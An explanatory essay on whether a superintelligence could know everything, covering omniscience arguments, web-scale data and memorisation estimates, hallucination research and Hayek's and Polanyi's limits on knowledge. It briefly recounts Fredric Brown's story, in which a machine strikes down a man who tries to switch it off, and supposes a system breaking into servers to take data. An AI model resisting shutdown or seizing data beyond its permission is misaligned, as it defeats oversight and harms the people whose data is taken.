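# Could a superintelligence gather all knowledge, and what would it still not know?

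## What it would mean for one machine to know everything

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Some forecasts describe one that keeps improving itself, holds everything on the Internet, thinks much faster than people do and eventually spreads its knowledge and computers across a whole galaxy. Omniscience, which means knowing every truth, would require more. A system could outperform every living expert in every subject and still not know what Julius Caesar ate for breakfast on his tenth birthday.

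### Where the picture comes from

Science fiction writers had imagined such a machine by the 1950s. In Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), a story of about 250 words, engineers join the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine that combines the knowledge of every galaxy. An official asks it a question that no single computer has been able to answer, whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies, and a bolt of lightning strikes down the man who tries to switch it off. Brown's characters assume that a machine that holds all knowledge can answer any question. But none of the computers held this answer beforehand, because it became true only when they were joined.

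Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question*, published two years later, distinguishes having all the data from being able to answer a question. It follows a line of computers over ten trillion years, from one that serves the Earth to one that serves the universe. For part of that time, each computer designs its own successor and hands over its data. People keep asking the current machine how to reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe, and it keeps replying that it has insufficient data. The final computer has all the data there will ever be only after the last star has gone out. Even then, it needs "a timeless interval" to work out how the pieces relate and find the answer. Asimov also gave these computers two things that no engineer can supply: links through "hyperspace" that carry questions across the universe instantly, and as much time as they need.

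In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good turned the idea into a technical argument. He considered a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, though Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* keeps it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's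 leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to give the word "superintelligence" its present meaning. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) defined it as a general intelligence that does far better than the most capable people "in every significant cognitive domain". He also pointed to the advantage that a new copy of a machine can start with everything its predecessors learned, while every human child has to start again.

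Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now, and it does best on work that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and also thinks better, roughly as people think better than other animals. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture, called this "an odd conclusion", and there is some reason to doubt it. A mind that runs a thousand times faster does a thousand years of thinking in one year, but the definitions don't establish whether more of the same kind of thinking would produce a better kind.

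### Three claims that people run together

Stories and forecasts of this sort usually combine three claims:

- One system could hold what the Internet holds.
- One system could do the same for a galaxy.
- No open problem would remain.

The first is largely a matter of storage, copying and access. The second adds distance, because signals take a long time to cross a galaxy. Neither achieves the third, because even a galaxy full of stored text doesn't contain a proof that nobody has found, unless something works the proof out. The third doesn't depend on the first either, since a mathematician can settle an open problem with a fairly small library. So a reader can accept that a machine will one day hold the whole Internet and still reject the rest.

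Holding a text is different from knowing what it is about. Engineers measure information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. This measure doesn't depend on truth, so a false birth date can take up as many bits as the correct one. Many philosophers want a stricter notion. In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, Floridi (2005) argued that meaningful data count as information only if they are also true, though he granted that the field has no agreed definition. On that view, a machine with a copy of the Internet has an enormous amount of data, of which an unknown part is information.

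The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out the traditional account of knowledge, in which a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified. On this account, a lucky guess isn't knowledge, and storing a true sentence isn't enough either. If a machine has copied two web pages that give different birth dates for the same person, it may have the right date, but it doesn't know the date until it has a reason to prefer one page to the other.

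Understanding something means grasping how it connects to other things. A person can see that it is raining without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand the rain, they have to grasp what it depends on. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, went further and said that understanding also shows how a thing would connect with other things that did not actually happen. This matters for open problems. A system that only stored records, however many, couldn't help an engineer work out how a bridge of a new design would behave in a storm, because no such bridge has ever existed.

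### Surpassing people and knowing every truth

Edward Wierenga's *Omniscience* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in 2025, gives the usual definition, that a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. Good and Bostrom define superintelligence only by comparison with people, so a machine could meet their definitions by any margin and still be ignorant of infinitely many truths.

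A superintelligence could know everything if enough intelligence made everything knowable. Heninger and Johnson (2023) deny that it would in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts. They give two reasons why a machine might have little room to outdo people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no amount of intelligence makes anyone good at it, which they call a low ceiling. They expect low ceilings for some predictions about the human brain, but think many other tasks leave a machine ample room to exceed human performance.

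Taken literally, omniscience may not be coherent. In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Grim argued that there is no set of all truths, and Wierenga lays out the steps. Suppose there is such a set, *T*, and let *t* be any truth. For each subset of *T*, it is true either that *t* belongs to it or that *t* does not. This gives a different truth for each subset, so there are at least as many truths as subsets of *T*. But Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members (a set of three things has eight subsets, and this holds for infinite sets too). There are therefore more truths than members of *T*, so *T* cannot be the set of all truths.

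Alvin Plantinga replied that a being could know every truth without there being a set that contains them all. He noted that a parallel argument shows there is no set of all propositions, yet it makes sense to say that every proposition is either true or false. The reply seems good, but it doesn't help a machine, because arithmetic alone supplies an endless list of truths (1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on) and a finite memory can't store them all. A machine could work out any such sum, so a fair test is whether it can produce the answer when somebody asks.

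Another old objection concerns point of view. Norman Kretzmann imagined Jones, a hospital patient with amnesia who knows "I am in hospital" but doesn't know that Jones is in hospital. Someone who reads about him in a newspaper knows that Jones is in hospital, but can't know what Jones knows in the first-person way. If omniscience includes everything that anyone knows, only Jones could be omniscient. Wierenga has proposed a weaker definition, under which an omniscient being must know that "I am in hospital" is true from Jones's perspective at that time, but need not be able to think it as Jones does.

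The Jones case matters little to anyone who wants a cure or a proof. A more practical version of the claim leaves out trivial truths and private perspectives and covers only what people would care to find out. The prompt in Edge's *The Last Question*, which shares its title with Asimov's story, is what proportion of all significant knowledge humans could eventually attain with the help of intelligent machines, if the sum of that knowledge is finite.

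### Laplace's intelligence

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the strongest version of this idea in *Essay on probabilities* in 1814. He imagined an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. To it, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. The argument assumes strict causation, in which each state of the universe is the effect of the one before and the cause of the one after.

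Laplace's evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one comet and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and the comet came back in 1759. Laplace held that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference is human ignorance. He was describing an intelligence from which the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed", not forecasting a machine. The passage introduces a book about probability, which people need because they lack such an intelligence.

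The passage is useful because it lists three separate requirements: the laws, the complete present state, and the power to calculate. Any one of them can be missing when the others are met. Heninger and Johnson concentrate on the present state. Every measurement leaves some error, and in a chaotic system, where small errors about the present grow exponentially, that error eventually makes the forecast useless. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) focuses more on calculation. If a superintelligence discovered the exact laws of physics, it would have something like a program whose output is the future, and sometimes the only way to learn a program's output is to run it.

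### An order for judging the claim

Whether a machine could answer some particular question is easier to judge in stages, beginning with the cheapest way of getting an answer:

1. Is the answer recorded anywhere that the system can reach?
2. If so, can the system recall it, and tell it apart from wrong answers?
3. If there is no record, can the system reason the answer out from what it already has?
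4. If reasoning isn't enough, could a measurement or an experiment supply the missing facts?
5. With the facts and the rules in hand, could any computer finish the calculation?
6. Is it a question of fact at all?

The last of these could just as well come first. It comes last because many disputes are partly about facts, and it is often hard to see what else people disagree about until the facts are known.

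*The Structure of Opacity*, last edited in May 2026, similarly sorts problems by five kinds of limit. Intelligence-limited problems need only the right idea, proof or experimental design, and according to the essay a superintelligence should be very strong at these. In resource-limited problems, people know what computation or experiment they need but lack the resources to carry it out. A superintelligence could cut the waste but "cannot make atoms free". In data-limited problems, the relevant facts were never measured, or their traces are gone or hopelessly mixed up with other causes. Preference-limited problems depend on what people want, and people want different things. In simulation-limited problems, the rules and the starting point may be known well enough, but someone still has to work through the process step by step. For example, the pressure of a gas is easy to calculate, but it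 is hard to predict which of its molecules will hit a particular patch of glass at noon, because every convenient summary of the gas omits that detail.

The five kinds match the later stages of the list fairly well. Recording and recall have no counterpart among them, since the essay is mainly about questions nobody has answered yet. The essay also warns that often the only way to discover that a problem has no shortcut is to look for one and fail. This applies to both schemes, so a "no" at the third stage may just mean that nobody has had the right idea yet. A "no" at the fifth stage can also be provisional, unless it has been proved.

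### Ten test questions

We can't judge in the abstract whether a machine could know everything, so specific questions work better. The ten below cover a wide range of subjects, and how hard a question sounds is a poor guide to where it belongs in the order above.

1. When was a person born whose birthday appears on one web page? The date is on that page and on no other.
2. What wage would a given worker accept tomorrow? The question is about one person and one job, and average pay in the trade is a different matter.
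3. Is a new drug safe after ten years of use? "New" means here that no patient has yet taken it for that long.
4. What is dark matter made of? Astronomers infer this unseen material from its gravitational pull on galaxies and on light.
5. What is happening now across the galaxy?
6. Does a program that searches for a contradiction in standard set theory ever stop? Standard set theory is a collection of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. The program derives one consequence after another and halts if it ever reaches a contradiction.
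7. Will it rain in London a year from today?
8. What did a lost play say? Audiences once heard it, and no copy survives.
9. What will the system itself decide tomorrow?
10. How should a government divide a fixed health budget? More money for one group of patients means less for another.

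## Collecting, storing and recalling what is on the Internet

Whether one machine could hold everything on the Internet depends first on how much there is. Engineers count text in tokens, the units in which a language model reads, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. (A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models.)

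### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the amount of text in Google's index in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later revised with figures for 2024. They put the index at about 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is some 440 trillion tokens. Once they allowed for the uncertainty in each figure, their central estimate was 510 trillion, and they thought the true number could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They expected growth of no more than 10% a year, so the central figure for 2026 would be at most about 620 trillion.

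Search engines reach only part of the web, so the same researchers estimated its full size from the number of Internet users instead of the number of pages. They estimated that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion over all years. They also converted images and video into an equivalent amount of text, and got 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. That conversion is rough, and video files need far more storage than text.

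They arrived at a lower figure for training a model, about 400 trillion tokens. They threw out poor text, since only 10% to 40% of the text collected from the web is good enough to train on, and then counted the rest several times, because a model can learn from the same page more than once. They expected developers to use up this stock around 2028. The 510 trillion figure is better for estimating storage, because each page needs to be stored only once.

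At 4 bytes a token, 510 trillion tokens take up about 2,000 terabytes. That would fit on sixty-eight 30-terabyte hard drives, and the text of the whole web would fit on a little over 400. Any large company could afford that many, so storage isn't the difficulty, at least for text.

Keeping the copy complete is harder. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, possibly because old pages vanish about as fast as new ones appear. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that 2% to 16% of links stop working each year. If a system copied the web only once, its copy would soon be out of date, and if it started late, it would miss the pages that had already vanished.

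### What a collector can't reach

Most of the text that people type never appears on a page that a search engine can find. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold about as many. On those figures, the searchable web is between a fifth and a third of the total. They doubt that developers will get much use out of the rest, because training on private messages would badly violate their writers' privacy, the text is probably worse than ordinary web pages, and rival companies each control a piece of it.

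Owners of public pages can also refuse access. Newspapers and journals put articles behind paywalls, and any site can tell crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk, to stay away. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, began blocking AI companies' crawlers by default on sites new to its service.

Copyright holders have also gone to court. In June 2025 an American judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but could not lawfully build a library of pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. If other courts follow the ruling, anyone with enough money could lawfully buy a great many books and train a model on them.

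None of these barriers is a limit on intelligence. Governments could change the law, companies could sell access, and a system willing to break into servers could take a lot of data without permission. But a system that obeys current law will miss most private conversation, as well as everything people know but have never written down.

### Fitting the text into a model

A language model stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. It doesn't keep a copy of the pages it was trained on. So a second question about size is how much a parameter can hold.

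Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation using random text, which contains nothing to understand. They built strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704, and no rule or pattern can shorten it. They trained small models on these strings, then calculated how many bits a model's predictions saved in writing the strings down, and counted those bits as memorised. A model that has memorised a string gives each correct next token a high probability, so the string can be written in very few bits.

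The models memorised all of a small set of strings. As the researchers added more strings, the total amount memorised rose until it reached a limit, which was proportional to the size of the model, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra room went unused. The researchers call their figure a lower bound, because training doesn't always find the best setting of the parameters.

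If good compression shrinks text to a tenth of its size, from 32 bits per token to 3.2, the searchable web's 510 trillion tokens would take up about 1,630 trillion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model would need roughly 450 trillion parameters to hold all of that text word for word. The largest model that Li (2026) used for comparison in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* had 1.6 trillion parameters, so this one would be about 280 times as large.

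This estimate extrapolates far beyond the random-string experiment, whose models had at most 20 million parameters. The number of bits stored per parameter also seems to depend on how the experiment is set up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same general method with a different family of small models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model would need about 2,000 trillion parameters to store the web.

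Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured 2 bits per parameter, but they counted facts, however worded, rather than raw text. They trained models on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The 2-bit figure holds when each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, and it falls to 1 bit at 100 times. Their figure is therefore more useful for judging how many facts a model can store, while the 3.6 figure is more useful for judging how much raw text it could recite.

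Facts also take much less room than the sentences that carry them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain about 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters. That is under 0.7 bits a word, while the text would take about 4 bits a word even after good compression. Many web pages also repeat one another, so the facts on the web must take far less room than its text, though how much less is hard to say. Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a public database of simple facts that leaves out most of what the web contains.

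### Searching instead of remembering

A system can keep web pages in an archive instead of in its parameters, and look up and read the relevant ones when someone asks a question. Chatbots already do this when they search the web.

The archive is better than a model's parameters for storing plain facts. It keeps a date exactly as the page gave it. An engineer can add a page in a second and correct or delete it later, whereas a model's parameters stay as they were when training ended. The archive also keeps the address of every page, so a reader can check where a claim came from.

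Li's results show that models are poor at recalling obscure facts from memory. Li tested models of very different sizes on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Scores rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, so each further step in obscurity requires about ten times as many parameters as the last. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist whose papers had between 10 and 50 citations.

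Newer models of the same size were no better at this than older ones. They are much better at reasoning, and by one estimate that Li cites, a model's ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li's explanation is that a skill can be packed into less space once somebody finds a better way to teach it, but an arbitrary fact can't. For example, the year a minor university opened can't be worked out from other facts. If there are about 500 plausible years, specifying the right one takes about 9 bits, and better methods can't reduce that number.

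A system can use knowledge stored in its parameters without first identifying it as relevant, whereas a search requires some idea of what to look for. A chemist who doesn't suspect that a result in another field bears on their problem won't look it up, and neither will a machine that relies on its archive for everything. There is also some evidence that limited capacity helps models learn general patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to pick up general patterns. The researchers suggest that a model with no room left for separate examples has to find what the examples share.

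A system that aimed to know as much as possible would probably store general knowledge in its parameters and specific facts in an archive. It would still need to notice when its own memory was unreliable, which language models have been bad at.

### Why models invent birthdays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

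Researchers call a confident false statement of this kind a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues explain it by comparing writing with a simpler task, in which a program reads statements, half of them true and half of them random errors, and marks each one as valid or not. The program can learn to catch spelling mistakes because spelling has patterns. But people's birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentioned a person's birthday, the program can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones and has to guess.

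Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, and the paper proves a relation between the two:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of a model's statements that are false. V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is 1/364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the text it learned from, and it is usually small after the first stage of training. A coin toss has a misclassification rate of one half, for which the formula gives an error rate close to 1, so nearly every birthday the model supplies for a person it has never read about will be wrong.

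We can estimate how often a model ends up in that position using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose you write down every birthday in a large pile of newspapers, and a fifth of the entries turn up only once. Then the chance that the next birthday you read will be new is also about a fifth. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied this to language models. A model that imitates its training text faithfully will produce "new" birthdays about as often as fresh text would, but nothing in its training text shows which of them are true. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

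The theorem gives no reason to expect such errors about facts that appear several times, or about things that follow rules, such as sums. In practice, the errors decline more gradually as a subject becomes more common. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models were more likely to make things up the rarer the subject was in their training text. In its own tests, models treated concepts that don't exist much as they treated real but rare ones.

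A model can escape the theorem by saying "I don't know". Developers could encourage this in the second stage of training, when they turn the raw model into a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests encourage guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a one-in-four chance of being right then scores a quarter of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose half a point on average, and the model would do better not to answer. This seems right, but it explains why models keep guessing better than it explains how they could reliably tell what they know.

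### How current systems score

One widely reported test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, already takes a point off for each wrong answer. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A model scores 100 if it gets everything right, −100 if it gets everything wrong and 0 if it gets as many right as wrong. It loses no points for declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the best models scored barely above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

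Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Together with its score of 67, this implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. So when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, does so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate on the list. That is an achievement, but a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, is close behind at 8%. A model can get a low rate without knowing much, simply by declining most of the questions.

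Access to the web doesn't remove the errors. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search, on questions that American voters were typing into Google before the midterm elections. The services cited about ten web pages for each answer. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

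On voting questions, about a third of Claude's answers were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude and Copilot accounted for three quarters of the clear errors in the test, and Gardner reports that which service a voter used made more difference than which question they asked.

Voting rules are hard to look up even though governments publish them. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that the rules differ between states, counties and even precincts, and that many change with every election. A search for a deadline will therefore turn up many pages that are correct for another place or year.

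### False pages and copied errors

Some of the pages are wrong. For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked for a guide for an address in every county in the United States. In 48% of cases, the chatbots didn't say which congressional district the address was in. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT took the wrong district from a website with mostly AI-generated text. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that anyone had cited it.

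One source had the wrong district, and then ChatGPT gave the same wrong district in its answer. If somebody had pasted that answer into a blog, a system that copied all three pages would have three records of the same mistake. Copying the Internet therefore doesn't amount to knowing what it is about. A perfect copy would contain all the contradictions between pages, and even pages that agree may do so because one copied another.

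Agreement between two websites is much stronger evidence when they found the information independently. Suppose each site gets birthdays right 80% of the time, its mistakes fall evenly over the other days of the year, and both give 9 May for the same person. If each found the date independently, it is more than 99.9% likely to be right, because two independent mistakes would rarely land on the same day. If the second site copied the first, the date is still only 80% likely to be right.

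Now suppose that the two sites disagree, and that the first is right 95% of the time and the second 80%. The first site's date then has a 79% chance of being correct, the second site's has about 17%, and there is a 4% chance that both are wrong. A system that calculated these probabilities would have a reason to prefer the first site's date and a measure of how strong that reason was.

To use this method, a system needs to know how reliable each site is and who copied whom. It can work out a site's reliability by checking its other claims against official records or other good sources. It can detect copying by comparing dates, wording and above all mistakes, since two people working separately seldom make the same odd mistake. It should also consider how the author could have known what they claim, and whether they had something to gain. Historians and journalists already do all this, and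 a machine might be able to do it for 250 billion pages, which is too many for people to check.

Language models learn on their own, in a crude way, to tell useful sources from junk. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much junk text and found that the models then stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. When they put a marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address shows that a page comes from Wikipedia, the loss shrank from twentyfold to twofold, even though nobody had told the models that the marker was a good sign. However, the junk in this experiment was merely useless, whereas a liar can copy the style of a reliable site.

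Deliberate falsehoods are a harder test, and chatbots handle them fairly well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they corrected false stories about three quarters of the time. In one case, Google's Gemini called a claim false and traced it to a Russian campaign to shift the blame for a missile strike or similar attack.

Weighing sources will probably get harder because machines now write so much. In 2024, OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, a figure that Villalobos and colleagues cite. That is more than 36 trillion words a year, about a tenth of all the text on the searchable web. Most of it never becomes a public page, but the more of it does, the weaker the evidence that agreement among many pages provides.

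### The birthday on a single page

The first test question was to find a person's birthday that appears on one web page and nowhere else. A system with an archive can find it if a crawler copied the page before it disappeared and the page contains enough detail to distinguish this person from others with the same name.

A system that relied on its parameters to recall everything on the Internet would probably fail, even if it had enough room. A birthday carries about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of everyone alive come to some 70 billion bits. Leaving aside the names, 35 billion parameters could hold them at 2 bits per parameter. But a fact must appear hundreds of times in training to be stored that efficiently, and a birthday posted on a single page would appear only once in each pass through the web. Developers could repeat the page, but they would have to do the same for every other rare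 fact, and looking the page up takes much less computation.

The system can't compare the date with a second source, but it can judge the page where it found it. If the page is an official register of births, the system has good grounds for believing the date and can fairly be said to know it. If the page is a fan site that lists wrong birthdays for other people, the system has only found a date and should say how doubtful it is.

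## Knowledge that was never put on the Internet

A crawler can only copy what people have written down or recorded, which leaves out much of what they know. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about knowledge that is too local, or goes out of date too fast, for anyone to bother publishing it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about knowledge that nobody can put into words.

### Facts scattered among people

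Supporters of central planning wanted one authority to decide what a whole economy would produce. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind could have all the relevant information, because it exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people. He granted that if one mind did have it all, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic.

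Hayek was thinking of facts about a particular time and place. A factory manager knows that a machine is standing idle this week, and a shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Hayek thought such facts were as useful to society as knowledge of better techniques. But they don't stay true for long, and statistics can't convey them. To produce a total, a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

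That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, which Hayek says they learn from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. The price would also rise if someone found a new use for tin. So a system that collected every price in the world would have a very good summary of what people know, but it often couldn't work out the facts behind it.

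### Skills that people can't describe

Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps their balance without being able to say how, and may even be wrong about how they do it. People also recognise faces without being able to say how. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated. He recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

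Polanyi argued that a learner who has mastered the separate movements of a skill still has to discover how to combine them. He knew that researchers could film a skilled worker and identify some of these movements, but he said the worker had the skill before anyone analysed it. Teachers can pass on skills only because pupils work out for themselves what the instructions leave out.

Hayek's argument is about who holds the knowledge, and Polanyi's is about whether anyone can state it. Hayek's shipper could tell a stranger that a certain ship leaves Hull on Tuesday with half its hold empty, and the stranger could act on it. Many people can ride a bicycle, but almost none can explain how. A machine could get the shipper's fact from a message, if it was sent in time, but it would need something other than words to learn to ride.

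### Recording people at work

Computers have removed part of Hayek's difficulty. A planner in 1945 had to work from totals, but a database can keep a separate record for every machine and every box on a shelf. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, 2025) gives the example of Walmart, which began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987 and by 1991 had a system that generated each store's orders automatically. With such data, a head office can find surplus stock that once only the local shopkeeper would have noticed.

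Machine learning avoids part of Polanyi's difficulty, because a neural network can learn a skill from examples without a description of it. Companies are now collecting such examples on a large scale. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour: she sold herself to the robots"; 易, 2026) describes a Chinese clothing factory that pays its workers an extra 10 yuan (a little over a dollar) an hour to sew with cameras on their heads. The retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of video from up to 600,000 people in real settings within two years. Nvidia trained its robot model GR00T 2 on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, and the model's progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. However, video doesn't capture force and touch well, and a robot's body differs from a person's.

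AI developers also want data from office work. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take some screenshots, to train AI agents. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, adds that OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors for real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs.

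A network that learns a skill this way may be like the cyclist. It can do the task, but its engineers can't read an explanation off its parameters. So Polanyi's limit still applies to putting the skill into words, but it doesn't stop a machine from learning the skill.

### Does the knowledge move to the centre?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to shift decisions from local people to headquarters. They model a firm with local managers, such as a café chain. When only the manager knows the neighbourhood, headquarters can't run the café without them, and local ownership works better in the model. A manager who owns the café can keep running it if talks with the chain break down, so they have more reason to learn what customers like. Once AI turns that knowledge into data that headquarters can hold, headquarters can run all the cafés together and gain from coordinating them.

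Headquarters also needs to be able to process what it receives. Suppose there are N similar cafés and headquarters can handle K of them at once. Central ownership is certain to produce more in the model if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of its uncoordinated value that this effort would keep without headquarters. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.3, λ must be at least about 6.5 to meet the condition if headquarters can handle only 20 cafés, but only about 1.3 if it can handle all 100.

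The paper predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Some of this began long before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of the market has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These figures fit the prediction, but they are better evidence about information technology in general than about AI. A firm can also centralise its decisions long before it centralises its knowledge. Mrs. Fields could use a forecast of customer numbers to decide how many cookies to bake, without knowing most of what its bakers and customers knew.

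In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, Goldfarb points out that headquarters also has unwritten knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains, while the chain's manual already sets out much of what a local manager does. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a café owner might be able to leave the chain. This is a good objection to the prediction about firms, but it matters less to whether one machine could gather the knowledge, because Goldfarb's argument also relies on AI making unwritten knowledge transferable.

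### What stands in the way

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024) that AI faces the same problem as Hayek's planners. He thinks AI can't predict a coin flip, or which young singer will become a worldwide star, because it lacks the data, not because such things are random. According to *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* in The Regulatory Review, he concedes that an AI might predict even the most complex events if it knew "everything about everything". But he thinks nobody could collect or process that much. By his account, then, the limit is practical, though enormous, and applies mostly to forecasting.

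Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, notes that algorithms may lack private information that people have, and that people sometimes conceal or falsify their preferences. He leaves open how much it would help to collect more data.

The journalist Timothy Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that knowledge will stay divided among many institutions. He accepts that AI may surpass people at almost every mental task, but doubts that a single system will do it all. Unlike a computer, which can be put to any use, knowledge is often useful only in its own field, so knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Rocket and chip companies keep much of their specialized knowledge in private databases, so Lee expects each industry to help build the best AI for its own work. Armies and weapons makers are unlikely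 to share what they know with a rogue machine.

The owners Lee describes don't want to share, which is a matter of incentive and law. Money, a new law or theft could overcome their refusal, as with paywalled pages. But Lee's conclusion could hold even if every company used the same model. A company can let a model read its files for one job and forbid the developer to keep them. Thousands of copies of the model would then read thousands of companies' secrets without any one copy having access to them all.

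People also have reasons to mislead whoever is collecting the information. A supplier whose costs are £80 will want the buyer to believe they are £95. A worker whose bonus depends on the number of repairs may record one repair as two. A very capable system could catch many of these lies, for example by estimating the supplier's costs from the prices of materials, energy and labour. Its estimate would be less certain if the supplier had a cheaper method unknown outside the firm.

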